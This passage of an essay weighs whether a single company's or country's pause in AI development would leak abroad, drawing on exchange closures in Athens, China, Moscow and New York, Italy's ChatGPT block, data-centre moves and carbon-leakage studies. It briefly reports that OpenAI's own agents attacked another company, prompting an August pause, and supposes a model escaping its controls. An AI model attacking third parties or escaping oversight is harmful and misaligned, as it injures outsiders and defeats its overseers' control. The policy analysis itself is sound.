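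It is too early to tell how much rivals have gained. After the August pause, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after Anthropic released an improved Fable, so the pause did not obviously set OpenAI back much. A gap in training this autumn would affect models released months later.

### Whether to pause if others may not

Anthropic changed its policy on pausing alone in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026).

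The sum above supports part of this reasoning. A company with no lead delays nothing by stopping, and may let a less cautious competitor take the lead. In the terms of the invented table, r would be greater than 1. But a company cannot measure its lead well, because it doesn't know what rivals have in training, and it has strong commercial reasons to judge the lead too small. If all the leading companies adopted the same rule and stayed close together, none of them would ever pause.

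The rule also fits some dangers better than others. If the worry is that somebody will soon build a very dangerous AI, a rival's progress can cancel the benefit of a pause. But OpenAI paused in August because its own agents had attacked another company. Stopping those agents prevented further attacks by them, regardless of what rivals trained. Anthropic paused some of its training the same month, six months after giving up the general promise.

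The opposing view is that a leader's restraint makes it easier for others to hold back. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

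That is a real example of following, but the step required only a small sacrifice. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, while one that pauses loses customers and perhaps its competitive position. Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. The evaluators could still make a later pause easier for rivals to match. A company currently cannot prove to its rivals that it has stopped training, but an outsider working in the building could confirm it.

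## When one country stops alone

A government that orders an AI pause can bind every company on its territory, so customers can't switch to a domestic rival. Customers and companies can still go abroad, though. Share markets offer some precedents, because governments have closed exchanges while related shares, funds and futures kept trading in other countries. When the Athens exchange closed in 2015, some trading moved to New York, and prices there turned out to be a good guide. When the Moscow exchange closed in 2022, prices of Russian shares in London fell almost to zero, and then London stopped trading them too.

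### Athens, 2015

At the end of June 2015 the Greek government closed the country's banks and stock exchange and restricted transfers abroad, to prevent a run on deposits. Shares last traded in Athens on June 26 and did not trade again until August 3. Investors outside Greece could still trade GREK, a fund listed in New York that tracks an index of 20 large Greek companies.

Investors traded more than 4.6 million GREK shares a day in the first days of the closure, compared with 1.2 million in the month before, according to Bloomberg's *Three-year-old ETF becomes only game in town for investors hoping to play* (2015). At about $10 a share, the extra trading was worth $34 million a day. If Athens would otherwise have traded $100 million a day, which is only a round assumption, the migration rate into the fund was about a third. The rate would be lower if an open exchange would have traded far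 more, as it might have with Greece apparently close to leaving the euro.

Trading in the fund also seems to have quietened once the Athens exchange reopened. ETF Trends (2015) reported that GREK's volume was below average on the day of the reopening, although Greek shares were plunging. Investors who had used the fund as a substitute for trading in Athens probably no longer needed it.

Betting on Greek prices moved abroad, but the Greek shares mostly stayed where they were. A Greek saver who owned shares in Athens couldn't sell them in New York, and the limits on foreign transfers made it hard to buy anything there as a hedge. Foreign investors mostly traded existing shares of the fund, GREK, among themselves. Only about $3 million of new money entered the fund in the five weeks, according to *GREK Holds Up Even As Greek Market Plunges* (2015).

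A similar European fund, run by the French firm Lyxor, fared worse. Lyxor stopped issuing and redeeming its units on June 29. *Lyxor Suspends Activity Of Greek ETF Amid Turmoil* reports that the fund fell 16% in Germany before the exchange there halted it at 2 p.m., and that the French and Italian exchanges also halted it. The Stuttgart exchange kept trading it and described business with small investors as "active", according to *Greek ETF Is Open For Trading In Stuttgart* (2015).

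GREK's price was a good forecast of the fall in Athens. On the last Friday of the closure, GREK was down about 20% over the month, and a New York trader quoted in *If Greek Trades in U.S. Are Any Guide, Athens Bourse May Have* (Kar-Gupta, 2015) expected Athens to open 19% to 22% lower. Athens fell 23% on Monday morning and finished the day about 16% down. GREK, which had lost 16.5% over the whole closure, barely moved that day.

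Some of that accuracy was luck, because more than a fifth of the fund was in Coca-Cola HBC, a bottler listed outside Greece, while bank shares in Athens fell by more than 30%. But Nadig (2015), in *Greece ETF GREK Shines During Turmoil*, explains that the fund's managers also worked for it by estimating the value of the holdings every day and moving as much of the portfolio as they could into American depositary receipts. A bank issues these certificates against foreign shares it holds, and investors trade them in the United States.

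Nadig contrasts this with a fund of Egyptian shares during the 2011 closure of Egypt's exchange. Some of the Egyptian companies still traded in London, but in volumes too small for the fund to keep creating new shares. Buyers bid up the existing ones to over 25% above the estimated value of the fund's holdings. When the exchange reopened, the fund's price crashed to match the market. A busy foreign venue can still give a poor price if nobody can add to the supply of what it trades.

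### China, January 2016

China's stops were much shorter. A new circuit breaker took effect on January 4, 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. According to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), by the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), the breaker closed the market on the afternoon of January 4 and again on January 7, half an hour after the opening. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

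The rule applied to some foreign investors. HKEX, which runs the Hong Kong exchange, warned that the rule would affect anyone buying Shanghai shares through the trading link between the two cities. It did not cover the separate shares that many mainland companies list in Hong Kong, Chinese shares in New York, or index futures in Singapore.

Reports disagree about whether selling moved to Hong Kong. *China halt gives investors new reason to shun Hong Kong stocks* (2016), a press report that survives in a blogger's copy, says the halts led investors to send sell orders to Hong Kong on January 4, when an index of mainland companies' shares listed there fell by as much as 4.4%. ETF Trends (2016) cites a *Financial Times* report that these shares suffered less selling than mainland-listed shares, partly because Hong Kong had no circuit breaker. Both could be true if some sellers moved to Hong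 Kong but placed too few orders to push prices down as far as in Shanghai. Neither report gives trading volumes.

Sweeney and Shen (2016) report in *China stocks rout on first market day of 2016 trips national trading* that an American fund holding mainland shares had fallen nearly 9% by midday in New York on January 4. The circuit breaker had stopped the mainland index at 7%. The extra two points might be the part of the fall that the halt had postponed. However, the main American indices also fell by more than 2% that day, which could explain the whole difference.

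The offshore future on mainland shares was the FTSE China A50 contract in Singapore. Its trading volume was 29% higher in January 2016 than in December, but this isn't good evidence of migration, because all kinds of investors were trading more that month. The Singapore exchange reported that volume in its futures on Japan's Nikkei index rose by 33%. Some trading could still have moved briefly without standing out in the monthly totals. If A50 trading had doubled on the two days of the halts, the month's total would have risen by only about a tenth.

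In *Derivatives Exchange of the Year* (2016), a profile that accompanied an industry award, SGX's head of derivatives said the A50 future had stayed "orderly and liquid" throughout. He was promoting his own product, but he didn't claim a surge in volume. The future could keep trading when the shares didn't because it settles in cash, so nobody has to deliver shares.

An older and longer restriction provides better evidence of a move. After share prices crashed in the summer of 2015, the Chinese government made it much harder to trade index futures on the mainland. *Information Transmission between China's IH and SGX FTSE A50 Stock Index Futures* (Wen, Li and An, 2022) compared a mainland future with the Singapore one before, during and after the strictest period. The restrictions drove investors out of the mainland contract, which lost much of its influence on prices relative to the Singapore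 contract. Neither the investors nor the influence fully returned after the government relaxed the rules.

After the New York Stock Exchange outage of 2015, by contrast, the exchange had its usual share of trading back by the next day. But that outage lasted less than four hours, and customers had no reason to expect another. A trader who has spent months learning to use a foreign contract and has seen the authorities at home change the rules overnight has less reason to come back.

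### Moscow, 2022

Russian shares last traded normally in Moscow on February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. The central bank then kept the share market closed for almost a month. Depositary receipts for many large Russian companies kept trading in London at first. *Russia* (Nadig, 2022), written on February 28, reports that 26 million Gazprom receipts had changed hands in London so far that day and that their price had halved. Without a figure for an ordinary day, we can't tell how much of this trading would normally have taken place in Moscow.

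The receipts then became almost worthless. An index of London-traded Russian companies lost 98% in the two weeks to March 2, and as much as 81% on the last day, according to Bloomberg's *Russian stocks in London wipe out 98% of value in two weeks*. London's own volatility halts paused trading in three of the shares at least 15 times in four hours. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, fell to one cent, according to Interfax's *Econ Ministry proposes delisting of Russian companies' securities on international exchanges*.

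The foreign venues stayed open for only a few days after Moscow closed. The New York exchanges halted Russian shares on February 28. London suspended the receipts of 27 companies on March 3, citing sanctions and the need for orderly markets in a notice quoted in Eurometal's *London Stock Exchange bans GDR trade in major Russian energy, commodity companies*.

Traders turned to Russia-linked securities that they could still trade. Masoni reported for Reuters that a fund holding Russian receipts jumped by more than 40% after London froze them. The fund had stopped issuing new shares, so, as in the Egyptian case, the rise may have reflected scarcity more than better news about Russia. In Hong Kong, weekly trading in the aluminium producer Rusal rose by almost 600% after the invasion. *US banks shun last Russian stock still trading in Hong Kong* (Lockett, 2022) reported that American banks would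 not handle the shares, even though Rusal was not on international sanctions lists, and that local brokers took the business. One bank executive feared a halt without warning, like the one in London that had left trades unsettled.

The Moscow exchange reopened on March 24 with 33 shares, four hours of trading and a ban on short selling, a way of betting that prices will fall. Foreigners could not sell until April. Prices rose by more than 10% in the first hour, according to *Russia's stock market is back with a bang after a month offline* (Warner, 2022).

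London's prices were a very poor predictor of prices when Moscow reopened, but they weren't necessarily irrational. A foreigner who bought a receipt might never be able to sell it, collect a dividend or exchange it for a share in Moscow, while a Russian who owned the share itself faced fewer of these risks. The receipt and the share were no longer close substitutes, and the ban on foreign selling also supported the Moscow price. In Greece, by contrast, a GREK investor could reasonably expect that once Athens reopened, the fund would be worth roughly as much as its holdings.

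### When New York is the market that closes

Greece, China and Russia all have smaller share markets than the United States or follow prices set partly elsewhere. When the US market, the largest, closes, trading abroad usually falls. Dodd and Frijns (2013), in *NYSE Closure and Global Liquidity*, studied foreign shares from 34 countries: 302 that also traded on the NYSE and 320 similar ones that traded only at home. The closures were American holidays and two days in October 2012 during Hurricane Sandy.

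On those days, the number of shares traded at home fell by 28% in the first group, where it should have risen if trading had simply moved. It fell by 22% in the second group, which had no NYSE trading to move.

If half the trading in a share normally takes place on the NYSE and half at home, a 28% fall at home means a migration rate of −0.28. But holidays are quiet anyway, because American investors are away and American companies publish little. If the fall in the second group would have happened even without the closure, trading in the first group was only about 8% lower than expected, which means a migration rate of −0.08. The closure probably caused some of the fall in the second group, so the true rate may lie between −0.28 and −0.08.

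Dodd and Frijns think trading falls elsewhere because traders lack the information they usually get from American prices. Several of their results fit this explanation. The extra fall was clear only for shares that normally did more than two-thirds of their trading on the NYSE. Trading also fell further in countries whose markets tend to move with the American one. An older study they cite, by Cheung and Kwan, found that Canadian volume dropped to about 60% of normal on American holidays, while Canadian holidays hardly affected trading in the United States. European satellite markets likewise depended on their primary markets more than the primary markets depended on them.

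Canadian companies make up 40% of the sample, but trading abroad also fell when they were excluded. The hurricane closure is a useful check because it was unplanned, and trading abroad fell by a similar amount. But it lasted only two days, and many American investors were dealing with the storm. The paper also lists Columbus Day and Veterans Day among the closures, although the NYSE normally opens on both. If the data count those days as closures, the measured effect is probably too small. A later version, *NYSE closure and global equity trading* (Dodd and Frijns, 2018), covers 36 countries and nearly a decade and again finds lower liquidity, along with less efficient prices.

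GREK doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Athens led price discovery in Greek shares, so trading in New York should have nearly stopped when Athens closed. But the closure lasted five weeks rather than a day, which may have given investors a reason to pay for a substitute and dealers time to work out a price. Much of the world was also following the crisis, and the important news came from political negotiations, not from Athens's order books.

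### Three ways around a national AI pause

If one country pauses AI alone, the pause could lose some of its effect. Residents could use services from abroad, developers could move their work or rent computers in another country, and foreign rivals could carry on, perhaps faster than before.

The first matters most for a country that mainly buys AI, such as Italy, and the last for a country that builds the leading models. If the United States ordered its companies to switch off their models, customers in Italy would lose them too. Evidence about a country that blocks an imported service is therefore of little use in predicting what would happen if the main exporter stopped.

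### Italy blocks ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because it saw no legal basis for using that data in training. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored the service on April 28. People elsewhere in Europe kept their access, so researchers could compare them with people in Italy to study the effects of the block.

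*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracks the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares changes in Italy with changes in other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, and then recovered.

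They also looked at searches for tools that get around internet restrictions, and at use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. They compared Italy with an artificial Italy, a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier figures had closely followed Italy's. Interest in these tools rose significantly in the real Italy but not in the artificial one. This suggests that programmers lost two days finding a way back to ChatGPT.

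The data don't show that this happened. Somebody who searches for a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, may never use one. Programmers may also have recovered by going back to their old methods or using another AI tool. GitHub users are better than most people at getting around a block, so even if nearly all of them did, the rate for the whole population would be lower.

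The size of the drop is doubtful too. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same two economists used daily data on over 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. That is hard to reconcile with an average fall of one half. Even if the estimate is right, losing half of two days' work would reduce a month's output by only about 5%. The block inconvenienced programmers, but it is unclear how much AI use it prevented.

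ChatGPT was then four months old, and few businesses had built it into their software. A company that depends on an AI model today can't sensibly run its customer service through an employee's VPN. To get around a block, it would need a foreign contract and perhaps a foreign subsidiary, and a regulator can find both. A block might therefore stop more business use now than it did in 2023, though individuals could evade it as easily as before.

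Open-weight models have also made blocks easier to get around. In January 2025 the Italian authority acted against the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, again over personal data. It could restrict the company's app and website, but anyone could already download DeepSeek's model and run it on other computers, including in Italy, without sending the company any data. That is a good outcome for a privacy regulator, but a government trying to stop people from using a dangerous model would have failed.

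### Moving the work

A laboratory under a national pause could try to continue abroad. Renting computers in another country takes days if any are available, while moving researchers takes months and building a large data centre usually takes years. A short pause would probably cause little relocation, because it would end before most moves were worth making. An open-ended pause would cause more, and so might a series of short ones if companies came to expect further pauses.

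Singapore gives an idea of how data-centre construction moves to other countries. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, mainly because of their demand for land and electricity, and began accepting a limited number again in 2022. Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, then grew from a very small data-centre market into one of the largest in the region. The pause probably contributed, since Johor is close enough to serve customers in Singapore. But land and power were also cheaper in Johor, and much of the growth came after the pause, during the AI boom, so some of those data centres would have gone there anyway.

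In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Two months is too short to tell whether projects have left. Developers often seek power in several places before choosing one, so a project that now goes ahead in Oklahoma may have been originally planned for both states. A move to Oklahoma would also stay within the United States, so it would not be leakage from a national pause.

Relocation also depends on whether a rule applies to a territory or to a company. The Chinese circuit breaker halted trading in Shanghai shares for investors in Hong Kong too, but it could not halt futures trading in Singapore. In the Rusal case, the venue was open and American banks stayed away, but brokers from other countries replaced them. If a pause applied only to computers on American soil, an American laboratory would have a reason to rent computers in another country. If it applied to American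 companies wherever they worked, the laboratory could continue only by breaking the law or becoming a foreign company. A pause on companies would still not prevent its researchers from resigning and joining a foreign company.

### What carbon leakage adds

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. If one country taxes carbon and another doesn't, some polluting production may shift to the second. They measure this with

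carbon leakage rate = extra emissions abroad / emissions cut at home

The carbon leakage rate has the same form as the migration rate. A rate of 14% means that for every 100 tonnes of emissions a country cuts, other countries emit 14 tonnes more than they otherwise would have.

That is also the average in a review of 25 modelling studies by Branger and Quirion (2014), *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* Most estimates were between 5% and 25%. When the models included a levy on the carbon content of imports, the average fell to 6%. The European Union has applied a levy of this kind to goods such as steel and cement since January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions.

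Studies of past policies tend to find less leakage than models predict. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022) examined companies with operations both inside and outside the EU's carbon market and found no evidence that they had shifted emissions out of Europe. However, carbon prices were low for most of the period studied, and the EU gave many factories free permits to discourage them from leaving. A strict policy without such help might lead to more leakage.

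The low rates are some reason to doubt that leakage would completely offset a national AI pause. Fear of leakage also helps companies that don't want regulation, and their warnings about climate policy have mostly gone further than the evidence supports. But the 14% figure can't be used as a forecast for AI, because a steel mill is expensive to move and its product is heavy, while an answer from a foreign model crosses the border at once and costs almost nothing to transport. Customs officers also can't inspect the answer to see what risks were taken in making it.

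A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but the harm from AI development that moves abroad depends on how careful the foreign developers are.

The comparison is most useful for showing how prices can shift activity abroad, which is less obvious than factories moving. Much of the carbon leakage in the models comes through fuel prices. When one group of countries burns less oil, oil becomes cheaper and other countries burn more. The market for advanced AI chips could work the same way, because factories can make only so many in a year. If American companies stopped buying them for training, rivals elsewhere could get more of them at lower prices, unless the United States also restricted exports.

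This could make a long pause much less effective. Suppose the best foreign developers are four months behind, roughly the lag of open-weight models, and the United States pauses training for a year. If those developers kept to their old pace, the pause would delay the frontier by four months. If cheaper chips let them work a third faster, they would make 16 months' progress in 12 and end the year where the Americans would have been without the pause, so the pause would not have delayed the frontier.

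The figure of one third is invented, and extra chips don't speed up every part of research. The foreign developers might also slow down without American models to copy. Still, a government that wanted to pause alone would have good reason to control chip exports at the same time. The United States already restricts sales of some advanced chips to China.

### Would governments stop together?

The American government has so far rejected a pause. On September 26, 2026, President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. If the United States doesn't pause, it becomes the obvious destination for AI work from countries that do. A pause in Europe alone would delay the most advanced AI very little while the leading American companies continued, though it could still protect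 Europeans from particular uses of AI.

Leakage is a serious argument against a long American pause that no other country joins, but a weaker one against a pause shorter than the American lead. It is not an argument against trying to get other countries to join, which is the usual remedy for leakage.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter asks for that kind of international effort. So does Dario Amodei's essay, which lists global cooperation as the last of its three steps. To reduce leakage, an agreement would have to include at least the United States and China, since either could continue without the other. It would also need to define what must stop, because a limit on the largest training runs, for instance, would let companies use the same chips for many smaller experiments. Governments would need a way to check each other's data centres and a policy for chips that would otherwise go to countries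 outside the agreement.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but as of October 7 neither government had publicly committed to pausing anything. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

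An incident channel could help with a pause caused by an accident. If an American model escaped its controls, China would learn of it sooner and might decide to check its own models. But China would be free to carry on, and might see an American stop as a chance to catch up. American share and futures exchanges faced a similar conflict of interest, and after 1987 they agreed in advance how far prices had to fall before both would stop, and for how long. For the dialogue to reduce leakage, the two governments would need a similar agreement, such as one requiring both to suspend training of similar models after a certain type of incident. Each would also need a way to confirm that the other had stopped, which is much harder than seeing that an exchange has stopped trading.
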